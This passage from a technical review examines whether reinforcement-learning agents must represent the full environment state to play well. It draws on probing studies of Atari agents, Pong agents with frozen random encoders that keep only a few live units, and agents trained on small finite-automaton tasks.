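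Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a grid whose states have four variables: the agent's two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Preserving all the optimal action values requires both coordinates and the colour. The two coordinates are enough to preserve the best action and its value, and one coordinate is enough to preserve the best action alone. An agent that plans using only that coordinate gets a suboptimal policy, even though some optimal policy depends only on that coordinate.

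An agent may therefore need finer distinctions during training than afterwards. This is a reason to expect a trained network to retain more distinctions than its task requires, but these results do not rule out the network losing a distinction once it has learned what to do.

### What self-supervised encoders preserve

Self-supervised encoders learn without reward, so they have no direct information about which distinctions between states a task needs. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) worked out when such encoders preserve these distinctions anyway. The paper calls a representation Q\*-sufficient if it merges only states with the same optimal action values, and π\*-sufficient if it merges only states with the same optimal policy. A training objective is sufficient in either sense if every representation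 that maximises it is sufficient in that sense.

The three objectives examined are based on mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Zₜ denotes the features at time t, and Aₜ the action.

- Forward information, I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ), is high when the current features and action predict the next features.
- State-only information, I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ), is high when the current features predict later ones without the action.
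- Inverse information, I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ), is high when the features before and after an action reveal which action it was.

Rakelly and colleagues proved that forward information is Q\*-sufficient for any reward that depends only on the state, given data that cover every state and action. For the other two objectives, they found small counterexamples in which an encoder maximises the objective but an agent using its features gets only half the best possible return. Inverse information remains insufficient even when the features must also predict the immediate reward.

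They then tested the objectives on a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and trained an agent on its features. The inverse-information encoder captured the fruit's position poorly, since the agent doesn't control the fruit and the fruit's position isn't needed to infer the agent's action. Agents using this encoder learned more slowly and ended with lower returns.

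In another version of the game, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so its current state doesn't help predict its later state unless the action is also known. A decoder could recover the gripper's state from the state-only encoder's features only about as well as chance, and the agent could at best move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The forward-information encoder worked in both games.

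An insufficient objective allows an encoder to discard information needed for control, but doesn't force it to. To produce the failure with inverse information, Rakelly and colleagues had to limit how much information the encoder could carry, because otherwise it could have kept the whole image. The state-only encoder failed without this limit. This matters for Atari probing because Rakelly and colleagues class the self-supervised encoder of Anand and colleagues as having a state-only objective. A high probe score for such an encoder does not guarantee that it has kept everything an agent needs.

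An encoder that captures more of the state can support worse control than one that captures less. In the eight-state Pong, an encoder that outputs only the kind of ball carries two bits of information, while one that outputs only the ball's side carries one bit. An agent given only the side can average the full 1.25 points, but an agent given only the kind can do no better than always moving the same way, which averages about 0.69. A probing study that ranked the two encoders by the amount of information recovered would therefore place the one less useful for control first.

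An encoder can also capture more than a task requires. The forward information objective rewards an encoder for representing everything predictable, so Rakelly and colleagues warn that a network of limited size might use its capacity to represent a complicated moving background rather than the fruit.

They also trained the agents' value estimates directly toward nearly optimal ones. The average error was about the same with sufficient and insufficient features, but the insufficient ones still produced worse policies. They attribute this to small errors in a few states, which can change the agent's behaviour substantially while barely affecting an average over many frames.

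### Reasons to keep more than the minimum

Many agents learn to estimate values as well as choose actions, and values usually depend on more of the state than the best action does. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from the game Ninja. Two levels open with equivalent scenes, and the best action in both is to move right, but an ordinary agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. If each step of delay reduced a reward by 1%, the 10 points for finishing would be worth about 7.9 at the start of the short level and 6.1 at the start of the long one. To predict this difference, a network has to recognise the level, perhaps by the colour of its background.

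Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect in agents with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values. To play perfectly, an actor needs an encoder with only one code for each action, whereas a critic needs a separate code for each value. In the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, they compared agents whose actor and critic shared an encoder with agents whose actor and critic had separate ones. With separate encoders, the actor's features at one step carried 96% less information about its features at the next. For the critic, this information more than quadrupled.

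A probe on the actor alone could therefore miss much of what the whole agent has learned. But after training, such an agent can play without its critic, so the information in the critic may not be used to choose its actions.

The critic's features can omit distinctions that the actor needs. Garcin and colleagues describe an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The value depends on how many parts are left, while the best action depends on whether the current part is defective. With only the critic's features, the agent cannot tell good parts from defective ones, and its best option is to reject everything.

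It is unclear how much a policy gains from learning values. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier work in which fully separate networks learned far worse than shared ones, and argue that the policy network relies on value estimates to learn useful features. Garcin and colleagues found that separate networks performed better than a shared one, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters.

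The critic also affects what the agent explores. In the separated agents, the actor's features carried 37% more information about values than the shared features did, even though the actor wasn't trained to predict values. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the critic's estimates steering the agent toward data that was more informative about values. The actor extracted about the same share of that information as the shared features did.

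Even exact values do not, on their own, determine an environment's transition probabilities, so they do not amount to a world model. For a fixed policy, the values V satisfy V = r + γPV, where r contains the rewards, P the transition probabilities and γ the discount on future reward. *On the Limited Representational Power of Value Functions* (2024) uses the fact that for any V and any P, the rewards r = (I − γP)V satisfy this equation.

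Having several goals does more to force finer distinctions between states. If the agent in the eight-state Pong sometimes had to let every ball except the bonus balls go past, it would need four classes instead of two. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar effect for agents that plan with a model. A model is good enough if it produces the same value updates as the real environment for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions. Enlarging either set can rule out more models, and when the sets contain every possible policy and value function, only a perfect model is good enough. The theorems about agents with many goals rely on the same kind of constraint.

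## Atari agents whose features reveal little about the game

In principle, an agent trained on a single reward could play perfectly while representing very few of the differences between states. Anand and colleagues first reported weak decoding in trained agents in an appendix to their 2019 paper, where they probed agents for 22 Atari games. In 20 of the games, the state was harder to decode from the agent's features than from those of a network with random weights.

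### The benchmark

The paper is mainly about self-supervised encoders, and it introduces a benchmark for comparing them. The benchmark has labels for 308 variables across the 22 games, in five categories:

- the position of whatever the player controls
- the positions of small objects, such as balls and missiles
- the positions of other objects, such as enemies
- scores, clocks and lives
- everything else, such as whether each brick in Breakout is still there

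A game's F1 is the average over its categories. Pong has four, so the ball's two coordinates together make up a quarter of its F1, and the two players' scores make up another quarter.

All the encoders had the same convolutional layers and produced 256 features per frame. The best of the self-supervised ones was the paper's own, SpatioTemporal DeepInfoMax, or ST-DIM. It trains on pairs of consecutive frames. Using its features for the whole current frame, it has to pick out each small patch of the next frame from a set of candidates that come from other frames. If φ(xₜ) stands for the features of the current frame and φₘₙ(xₜ₊₁) for those of the patch in row m and column n of the next one, the score for a match is

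φ(xₜ)ᵀ W φₘₙ(xₜ₊₁),

where W is a matrix that the method learns along with the encoder. The loss for each patch is

−log [ exp(score of the true patch) / Σ exp(score of each candidate) ],

which is small when the true patch scores far above the others. A second part of the objective matches the features of each patch with those of the same patch one frame later.

In Pong, most patches look the same in every frame, and many of those that differ contain the ball or a paddle. ST-DIM's features have to indicate where these objects are to match the patches correctly. Reconstructing the whole screen depends less on this information, because a ball covers only a few pixels and leaving it out adds little to the error. On frames from trained agents' games, ST-DIM had an average F1 of 0.41 for small objects, compared with 0.27 for an encoder that predicted the pixels of the next frame and 0.14 for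 one that compressed and reconstructed the current frame.

### Results for trained agents

Anand and colleagues trained an agent on each game for 50 million frames with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. They recorded the agents playing, with random actions on one step in five to add variety. They fitted probes to the 256 features that each agent uses to compute its action probabilities and value estimate.

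| Game | Agent's average score | Majority guess (F1) | Trained agent (F1) | Untrained network (F1) | ST-DIM (F1) | Supervised network (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Boxing | 93 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Asteroids | 489,862 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
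| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Mean of all 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

On average, the agents' features score about a quarter of the way from the majority guess to the supervised network. The untrained network scores 40% of the way, and ST-DIM about three quarters.

Pong is the best example of strong play, but Breakout and Boxing are better examples of lost information. In those two games, the trained agent's features were clearly less readable than an untrained network's. In Pong, the untrained network did almost as badly as the agent, so there is little sign that training made the features less readable. The agent's 0.09 is low compared with ST-DIM's 0.79, which shows that the same architecture can represent Pong's variables in a form that a linear probe can read.

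Tennis is the only game in which the agent's features had a higher probe score than the untrained network's, but this agent lost more points than it won. Its features also scored higher than the supervised network's, so a high probe score does not guarantee good play.

Five of the 22 agents, those for Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Tennis and Venture, had learned nothing useful and had an average score of zero or less. An agent must play well to be a counterexample, but leaving these games out reduces the gap only slightly, to 0.26 for the agents against 0.35 for the untrained network. In the remaining 17 games, the agent's features tied with the untrained network's in Asteroids and did worse in the other 16.

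The weak results do not all come from agents that play poorly. The agent for the submarine game Seaquest did play poorly, averaging 1,620 points, while the human reference score in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) is about 42,000. But the agents for Boxing and Demon Attack far exceeded the human reference, with 93 points against 12 and 428,165 against 1,971. Their features still did worse than the untrained network's, though only slightly in Demon Attack (0.16 against 0.19).

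### How much the low scores mean

#### Near misses count as errors

The probes had to predict each variable's exact value. Suppose an agent's features gave the ball's height to within two pixels in either direction, with all five values equally likely. The best probe would be right only a fifth of the time. If the ball moved over a range of 160 pixels, a regression on the same features would have an R² above 0.99. An agent with this information could probably place its paddle well enough, but its features would score poorly on the benchmark.

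Random networks have shown such a difference. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, passed Pong screens from random play through six encoders with random weights. Linear regressions on the encoders' outputs then predicted the positions of the ball and paddles on held-out screens with an R² of 0.83 to 0.985. The untrained network of Anand and colleagues had an F1 of only 0.17 on random play in the same game. Besides the scoring, the inputs to the probes also differed. Norton's regressions used 3,136 numbers computed from four frames, while the benchmark's probes used 256 numbers computed from one. Even so, a network with an F1 as low as 0.17 could still pass on most of the information about where things are.

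#### The targets include scores and clocks

A clock rarely affects what an agent should do next, but it can largely determine a game's average F1. In Boxing, a self-supervised encoder called CPC had an average F1 of 0.29 on random play. It scored 0.79 for the clock and 0.56 and 0.59 for the boxers' scores, but only 0.04 to 0.19 for their coordinates. The trained Boxing agent scored 0.12, compared with 0.30 for the untrained network, and the clock and the scores could account for the entire gap. Anand and colleagues report the agents' results by game and not by variable, so readers cannot check this from the published numbers.

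This explanation fits Pong less well. The four categories average 0.09, so none of them can be much above 0.36, even if the probe failed completely on the other three. The ball's exact position was therefore hard to decode from the agent's features, even though the agent lost no points.

The labels also leave out part of the state. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which describes the software that runs these games, fully predicting the player's paddle in Atari Pong requires knowing the last 18 actions. None of the six labelled variables records them, so a perfect score on the benchmark would not show that an encoder captures Pong's full state.

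#### The probes read one layer

Anand and colleagues probed the last layer before the agent's outputs. Earlier layers may well hold more information, since later layers can only transform or discard what they receive. But the agent has no memory and chooses its action from the last layer's 256 features alone, so information missing from those features cannot affect the action. Probing only this layer therefore weakens the claim that the network lacks the information more than the claim that the agent doesn't use it.

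The features also don't have to encode the information in a form that the probe can decode. The agent's final layer computes one number for each of Pong's six actions as a weighted sum of the features, and only the differences between these numbers affect the action probabilities. The policy therefore depends on at most five weighted sums of the features, and the value estimate depends on one more. Training has to make these six sums useful, but it doesn't directly push the network to provide another that equals the ball's height on the screen.

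This could help explain how trained features can be less readable than random ones. In Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier study by the same researcher, one measurement is the participation ratio of a layer's activations,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one of the layer's principal directions. If the variance is spread evenly over k directions, the ratio is k. A Breakout agent with a fully trained network had a ratio of 3.6 to 8.9 in a layer of 64 units, depending on the test conditions. Much of the layer's activity thus varied along a few directions. If the features in the 2019 agents were similarly concentrated, a probe would have had trouble recovering anything outside those directions. This is only a guess, because the agents and the layers differ, and a direction with little variance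 can still carry information.

#### The comparison favours ST-DIM

ST-DIM's match score is linear in the features of the current frame. Anand and colleagues write that this forces the encoder to learn linearly predictable features, which are what a linear probe measures. Part of ST-DIM's lead over the agents may therefore reflect the format of the information rather than the amount. The untrained network is a fairer comparison because it lacks this advantage, and the agents also scored below it.

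#### The agents saw one image at a time

Each observation combined the last two screens by keeping the brighter value of each pixel, and the experiments did not stack frames. A combined image may show the ball twice, which suggests its path but not which way it is moving. The Pong agent therefore won every point with little direct information about the ball's direction. Its success is more surprising as a result, but the agent also could not have based its play on the full state of the game. An agent might win by relying on something simpler, such as the opponent's paddle.

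#### Few researchers have followed up

Anand and colleagues call their results for agents preliminary and ask for a thorough study of different policies and models. They also cite two earlier papers for the claim that model-free agents have trouble encoding high-level information about the state. A brief search found no later study that repeats the measurement on stronger agents, so the evidence for this result is still one set of PPO agents from 2019.

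Goulão and Oliveira (2022), in *Pretraining the Vision Transformer Using Self-Supervised Methods*, considered using the benchmark to evaluate their encoders but decided against it because it covers only 22 of 62 Atari games and requires full-size frames. They instead tested how well a linear probe could predict an agent's actions.

### Whether probe scores predict performance

If good play required a readable state, encoders with higher scores on the benchmark should support better agents. Zhang and colleagues tested this with about ten ways of pretraining an encoder on recorded Atari games without rewards. They froze each encoder, trained an agent on its features for 100,000 steps, and compared the encoders' ranking on the probes with the ranking of their agents' performance.

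Zhang and colleagues tested the probes based on console memory on Boxing, Seaquest, Frostbite and Demon Attack, the four games that both papers covered. The rank correlation with performance was 0.527, where 1 would mean complete agreement. The p-value was 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. They also tried a much simpler probe, which only predicted whether a frame came with a reward. Its rank correlation with performance was 0.782, which was statistically significant.

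The weaker result doesn't show that readable state variables are useless. The correlation of about 0.5 is positive, and the experiment had too few encoders and games to distinguish it reliably from zero or from 0.782. The better result for reward probes fits the theory of state abstraction, in which only distinctions that affect reward and action matter. However, that theory also implies that a probe for an expert's next action should be among the best predictors, and across nine games this probe did less well than the reward probe, with a correlation of 0.39 or 0.57 depending on how Zhang and colleagues averaged performance.

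The study also concerns encoders trained before being given a task. Its results can help researchers choose an encoder for a new agent, but they don't show what an agent's own features contain once the agent plays well.

### Playing Pong through three live units

Norton produced agents in which very little information can reach the action, rather than testing what a probe can recover from a large layer.

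In these agents, three convolutional layers turn the last four frames into 3,136 numbers. These layers form a frozen random encoder, meaning their weights start at random values and never change. PPO trains only the layers that follow, the first of which has 64 units. Each unit takes its own weighted sum of the encoder's outputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the result is negative on every screen, the unit always outputs zero, gets no training signal, and cannot recover. Norton calls such units dead and the others live.

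In the earlier study, Norton trained five Pong agents of this kind and counted a unit as live if its average output was above 0.01.

| Live units out of 64 | Final score | Steps until the average score reached zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +18.8 | 70.5 million |
| 4 | +16.3 | 124.5 million |
| 6 | +19.5 | 103.7 million |
| 8 | +19.8 | 72.8 million |
| 8 | +20.1 | 44.6 million |
| 58 to 64 (trained encoder) | +20.7 | under 5 million |

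The agents with frozen encoders ended up nearly as good as those with trained ones, but even the fastest of the frozen ones took about nine times as long to reach an average score of zero.

#### Why so few units survive

Norton first took the number of live units as a measure of a game's complexity, because Pong left the fewest units alive, Breakout more, and Space Invaders the most. In a later study, Norton withdrew this conclusion and attributed most of the effect to how much a game's screen changes relative to its brightness.

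Most of a Pong screen is a bright, unchanging background, so the encoder's outputs differ little between screens. Norton measures this with the offset, the length of the average output vector divided by the square root of the total variance. The median offset is about 27.5 in Pong, 2.9 in Breakout and 1.3 in Space Invaders. When the offset is large, a unit with random weights tends to have the same sign on every screen, and units that are always negative stay dead.

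Norton tested this by subtracting the average Pong screen from every screen. With the same six encoders, the number of live units rose from 3–6 to 59–63. The agents also reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps, about as fast as agents with a trained encoder on ordinary screens. Subtracting the average also changes the overall size of the encoder's outputs, so the offset may not be the whole cause.

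Agents can play Pong well with 3 live units or with 63, and the difference depends largely on the background. The number of live units therefore doesn't measure how many numbers the game requires, although the agent with 3 live units shows that a few can be enough.

#### What three numbers can hold

In the three-unit agent, all the information the policy receives about the screen passes through three numbers. An idealised Pong has at least six continuous variables: the ball's two coordinates, its two velocity components, and the heights of the two paddles. Any continuous mapping from these six variables to three numbers must give some different states the same three numbers. The real game has a finite number of screens, so three sufficiently precise numbers could in principle distinguish them all, but the later layers can use only differences large enough to affect their output.

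If six variables are uncorrelated, the R² values of linear probes on three numbers can add up to at most 3, an average of 0.5. At least some of the variables must then be weakly decodable from this layer, however well the agent plays. In actual games the variables are correlated, because a good player's paddle follows the ball, so linear probes could exceed this limit.

Three numbers can still hold enough information to choose between moving up, moving down and staying put. One might reflect how far the ball is above or below the paddle, and another how soon it will arrive. Norton's analysis suggests that the agent's code is fairly coarse. The average activations for "up" were 127 units from those for "down" and 107 from those for "stay", but those for "down" and "stay" were only about 20 units apart.

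Two of the live units differed clearly between actions. The third, on its own, carried almost no information about the action but was correlated with the agent's value estimate, so Norton describes it as a value encoder. Removing it cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4. A trained PPO agent doesn't use its value estimate to choose actions, so the unit must also affect the policy, presumably in combination with the other two. Testing one unit at a time can miss such an effect.

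Norton also found that a small network could predict the agent's value estimate from the three units with an R² of 0.993. Because the agent computes this estimate from the same layer, the high R² mainly confirms that the other 61 units contribute little to it.

A more direct test comes from another agent with three live units, which Norton trained for 800 million steps. It scored +15.2 on average, and still scored +14.8 when Norton switched off the 61 units that counted as dead. When Norton switched off the three live units instead, it lost every point. This is good evidence that the three live units carry nearly all the information this agent's policy needs.

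These agents come closer than those of Anand and colleagues to showing that an agent can play well without fully representing the state, because the size of the layer limits what the policy can use, whereas the earlier result depends on what a linear probe failed to find. But they are not counterexamples to the claim that a good player must represent what matters to its actions, because the three numbers may contain exactly that. Norton's regressions also recovered the positions from the outputs of frozen encoders like these, so the network as a whole still contains them. Since those encoders had learned nothing, the positions were available much as they are on the screen, and their presence is little evidence of what the agent had learned to represent.

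#### How far the result extends

The five agents in the table played without sticky actions, a setting that makes the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers use this setting to stop agents from succeeding by memorising a fixed sequence. Without it, an agent may encounter only a small fraction of the game's possible states, and three numbers may be enough for those states alone.

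This explains only part of the result in Pong. The agent that scored +15.2 with three live units had a 25% chance of repeating its previous action at every step. In three other runs, Norton introduced sticky actions gradually, and the agents ended with 5, 7 and 11 live units and scores of +14.1, +18.4 and +18.7. Agents may need more live units to play at the highest level when they face more varied situations, but three runs are too few to establish this.

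In Breakout, three agents with frozen encoders and 20 to 24 live units scored 221, 303 and 351 without sticky actions, but 130, 26 and 26 when Norton tested them with sticky actions. An agent that had a trained encoder and had practised with sticky actions fell only from 388 to 298. Frozen-encoder agents trained with gradually introduced sticky actions scored just 49 to 63. The frozen-encoder agents' high Breakout scores therefore show good performance only in a game that responds the same way every time.

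In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and an agent can earn a moderate score without responding to the screen. One agent with a frozen encoder had no live units, so its network gave the same output on every screen. The agent kept moving up and scored 21.1, about 65% of the best score, because the traffic only delays the chicken. Agents with a trained encoder and the same training software scored more than 33, so 21.1 is not a high score by comparison.

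Counting live units can also mislead, because it doesn't show which units the agent relies on. Norton checks this by silencing the units counted as live, which should ruin the agent's play, and then those counted as dead, which should leave it about the same. The check failed in three of the later experiments. Norton did not run it on the newer Pong agents, so their live-unit counts may not match the number of units they rely on.

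The newer Pong agents on ordinary screens also played much worse. They ended with 3 to 6 live units, like several of the earlier ones, but none reached a training score of 18 in 50 million steps, and five of the six did not reach zero. The earlier agents trained for 100 to 200 million steps. Norton trained five other agents with different software and sticky actions, and these ended with one or two live units and never averaged a positive score. The evidence that a few units are enough for expert play thus comes from a handful of long runs in a single game.

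## Agents trained on tasks whose hidden state is known exactly

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses artificial tasks small enough to solve exactly, so every state variable can be labeled and the best possible score calculated. Neither is possible in Atari games, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent needed a variable that decodes poorly. A few of Allchin's agents earned a high reward without a decodable state, but most agents whose state was hard to decode also played badly.

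### Steering a hidden automaton

Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves from one state to another whenever it reads a symbol. A training episode lasts 4 to 32 symbols. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the symbol, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it is in control, and how many steps remain, but not the automaton's state. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

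The symbols seen so far determine the state, so an agent that knew the automaton's rules would have no uncertainty about it. The difficulty is learning what to track from a single reward at the end of each episode.

In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the automaton accepts if the number of 1s is even. Its state is therefore just "even" or "odd". If the agent controls the last step and knows the parity, it can choose 0 when the count is even and 1 when it is odd, and always succeed. If the environment controls the last step, the random symbol makes the final count even half the time, whatever happened before. The best possible success rate is therefore

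½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67 of the best rate. For other automata, Allchin works backward from the end in the same way. If V(q, r) is the best chance of success from state q with r steps left, and δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a, then

V(q, r) = ½ · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + ½ · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1).

A perfect parity player must know the parity when it controls the last step, and its choice at that step reveals the parity. No agent can therefore score perfectly on this task without any knowledge of the state. When the score is imperfect, performance and knowledge of the state can differ more.

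### Measuring reward and state separately

Allchin takes three measurements for each task:

- **Relative reward** is the agent's success rate divided by the best possible rate.
- **The state probe** is a linear probe for the automaton's state at every step, using new episodes that the agent plays.
- **The capacity test** trains the same kind of network on the true states, using random play, to find out whether it could represent them at all.

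The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Recovery is this gap divided by the gap a perfect probe would have. If the most common state accounts for 54% of steps and the probe is right on 74%, the gap is +0.20 and the recovery is 0.20 / 0.46, or about 0.43.

Most of the agents used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that updates a memory at each step. In the capacity test, the GRU predicted the state with an accuracy of 1.00, even on episodes four times as long as those in training. The architecture is therefore not the cause when a GRU trained by reward fails to represent the state.

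Allchin calls this failure a perception gap. If the state can be decoded from the features but the agent still plays poorly, the failure is a planning gap, and reward alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

### The training method matters

Allchin trained an early set of agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler method than PPO, deliberately chosen for its weakness. Their probe scores were at chance. Before trying PPO, Allchin wrote down two possible explanations, that A2C was too weak or that a single reward at the end of the episode could not teach the agents the state. The test compared A2C and PPO under two ways of assigning credit. "Equal" credit gives every action the full final reward, while "discounted" credit gives earlier actions less.

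The table shows the results for parity and for a second task, in which the symbols form a binary number and the automaton accepts if that number is divisible by 3.

| Method and credit | Parity: relative reward | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by 3: relative reward | Divisible by 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | | 0.48 | |
| A2C, equal | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | +0.02 | 0.66 | +0.15 |
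| PPO, equal | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +0.21 |

Under A2C, the parity agents did no better than random play, and almost nothing about the state could be decoded from their features. PPO raised both reward and decodability, though a relative reward of 0.80 means success in only 60% of episodes. Switching from A2C to PPO had a larger effect than changing the credit scheme, which supports the first explanation.

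Allchin also gave A2C five times as much training. On divisibility by 3, relative reward rose to 0.95 and the probe gap to +0.34, so the earlier failure was due only to too little training. On parity, neither measurement changed.

### Counters with more states

Divisibility by 3 belongs to a family of counting tasks, one for each divisor k. The state is the remainder so far. If the remainder is q and the next symbol is b, the new remainder is (2q + b) mod k. Allchin trained PPO agents on six of these tasks and compared their probe gaps with those of agents that also learned to predict the true state. The last column gives the first group's gap as a share of the second group's.

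| k | Relative reward | Probe gap | Share of recoverable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | +0.26 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.36 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.24 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.30 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.33 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.19 | 0.31 |

The share falls from 0.83 to 0.31, though not steadily, and the middle rows are quite uncertain because there were only five training runs per task. Reward falls too, so the agents that lost track of the larger counters had not found another way to play well.

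Changing the task could help the agents learn the state. For k = 5, Allchin added a symbol to each observation that identified the state a tenth of the time and was otherwise noise. Relative reward rose from 0.50 to 0.90 and the probe gap from +0.14 to +0.38. In another version, the agent could choose a symbol that left the state unchanged. This raised relative reward from 0.50 to 0.89, but the probe gap only from +0.17 to +0.27, little more than half the +0.47 of agents trained to predict the state. The gap may be small because these agents play well without fully learning the state, or because an agent that keeps the automaton in one state makes guessing the most common state more accurate, which leaves less room for a gap.

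### Permutation and merging automata

For k = 2, the new remainder is the latest symbol, because 2q is always even. Each symbol therefore merges the two states by sending both to the same remainder, and an agent needs to remember only the last symbol. Parity also has two states, but a 1 swaps them and a 0 leaves them as they are. Since no symbol merges the states, the agent has to take account of every symbol since the start.

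Parity and the counters with odd k are permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. A researcher can check for this property in the transition table before training an agent.

Allchin suggests a reason why such automata are hard to learn from reward. Suppose an agent chooses a 1 early in a parity episode. If any later symbol is random, the final count is equally likely to be even or odd whichever symbol the agent chose, so the reward says nothing about that choice. More generally, let c be the chance that the agent controls a step, and σ the factor by which one random symbol shrinks the differences between states. For an agent whose later choices ignore what has happened, the learning signal for an action with s steps still to come shrinks at least as fast as

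(c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ.

With ten steps remaining, the factor is about 0.001 for parity, where σ is 0 and c is ½, and about 0.37 for k = 5, where σ is about 0.81. If an automaton never leaves its accepting state, an early choice can keep its full effect on the reward.

This is only a candidate explanation. The bound need not hold for an agent that responds to later symbols, and PPO agents did learn to count for k = 3. In parity, an optimal player's early choices don't matter because everything depends on the last step. The agent has to learn to carry the parity forward to that step, and Allchin notes that learning signals from late steps can still shape the network's memory.

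Permutation automata can be hard to learn even when a network receives the right answer at every step. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained networks to track a running product of permutations. In one task, the 12 possible states fell into three groups of four. A transformer identified the correct group 99.96% of the time but the exact state only 24.98% of the time, so it was guessing among the four states in the group. A partial probe score may likewise mean that a network represents some distinctions between states perfectly and others not at all.

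### High reward without the state was rare

To test the pattern beyond hand-picked tasks, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five PPO agents on each. The sample deliberately included many permutation automata. The capacity test showed that the network could represent the state in these tasks. Allchin counted an automaton as a perception gap if its five agents' average recovery was below 0.5.

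The 106 perception gaps included 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others, so an agent can fail to learn the state even when the automaton merges states. Allchin also predicted that permutation automata would be easier when the agent had more influence over the outcome, but 30 of the 38 expected to be easy for this reason were perception gaps.

Only 2 of the 106 perception gaps had a relative reward of at least 0.85, and the median was 0.48. Together with the counts for the other 47 automata, this gives the following breakdown:

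| | Relative reward of at least 0.85 | Lower reward |
|---|---|---|
| State recovered | 26 | 21 |
| State not recovered | 2 | 104 |

Agents played well on 28 automata, and the state was decodable for 26 of them. If training often produced agents that succeed without representing the state, the count in the bottom-left cell should be much higher. The exact proportions depend on the mixture of tasks, and the permutation automata that Allchin expected to be hardest make up only about 1% of suitable automata generated at random.

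The threshold of 0.85 is also fairly lenient. Allchin kept an automaton only if the best play beat random play by more than 0.08. If the best success rate on an automaton is 0.90, random play could therefore have a success rate of 0.81, which is a relative reward of 0.90. A high relative reward in this sample does not always mean skilled play.

#### Checks on the probe

Because the agents played poorly in the 104 cases of low reward and low recovery, those cases cannot be counterexamples to the claim that competent agents represent their world, but the two exceptions could be.

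Several checks tested whether the agents in the perception-gap group really lacked the state. Allchin replaced the linear probe with a small nonlinear network, which still failed on 103 of the 106 automata. Allchin also fed the trained networks random play, in case the agents' own behaviour had produced an unrepresentative set of states. The linear probe then failed on 112 automata, including 102 of the original 106. Raising the recovery threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the number of perception gaps from 86 to 116, but permutation automata made up at least three quarters of the gaps at every threshold tested.

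Allchin also checked whether the agents needed the state. This involved merging states that had the same value and the same best actions at every number of remaining steps, then scoring the agents on the merged states. Merging changed the target in 28 automata but did not change the classification of any of them.

An agent may not need to distinguish even all the merged states to play well. Two states might call for different actions only on the last step, so an agent with ten steps left may not need to tell them apart if the next few symbols will merge them anyway. According to Allchin, the rare cases of high reward without the state were among the automata that do merge states, where an agent might do well by remembering only recent symbols. The two exceptions are therefore possible counterexamples, but neither clearly meets all three conditions.

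#### Tasks from real software

Allchin also extracted automata from existing rules and records. One, for the checksum in product barcodes, is a permutation automaton with 20 states. Agents trained on it reached only 0.18 of the best reward, with a probe gap of +0.03. Seven others came from logs of business and medical processes, such as loan applications and hospital billing. All seven automata merge states, and agents learned all of them. The permutation structure associated with perception gaps therefore exists outside the laboratory, but it may not be common in everyday workflows.

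### Decodable state with poor control

The 21 automata in the top-right cell of the table show the reverse failure, in which the state can be decoded from an agent's features but the agent plays poorly. In one of the hand-picked tasks, for example, the automaton accepts if the episode ends with the symbols 1000, and the state records how much of this pattern the latest symbols match. The probe gap was +0.62, but relative reward was 0.41. The state depends only on recent symbols, so it should be fairly easy to represent. Learning to produce the pattern is harder, since random play succeeds only one time in 16.

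In the nine hand-picked tasks where agents fell at least 0.25 short of the best relative reward, the probe gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. An agent's poor play is not enough to tell whether it lacked information about the state or failed to act on it.

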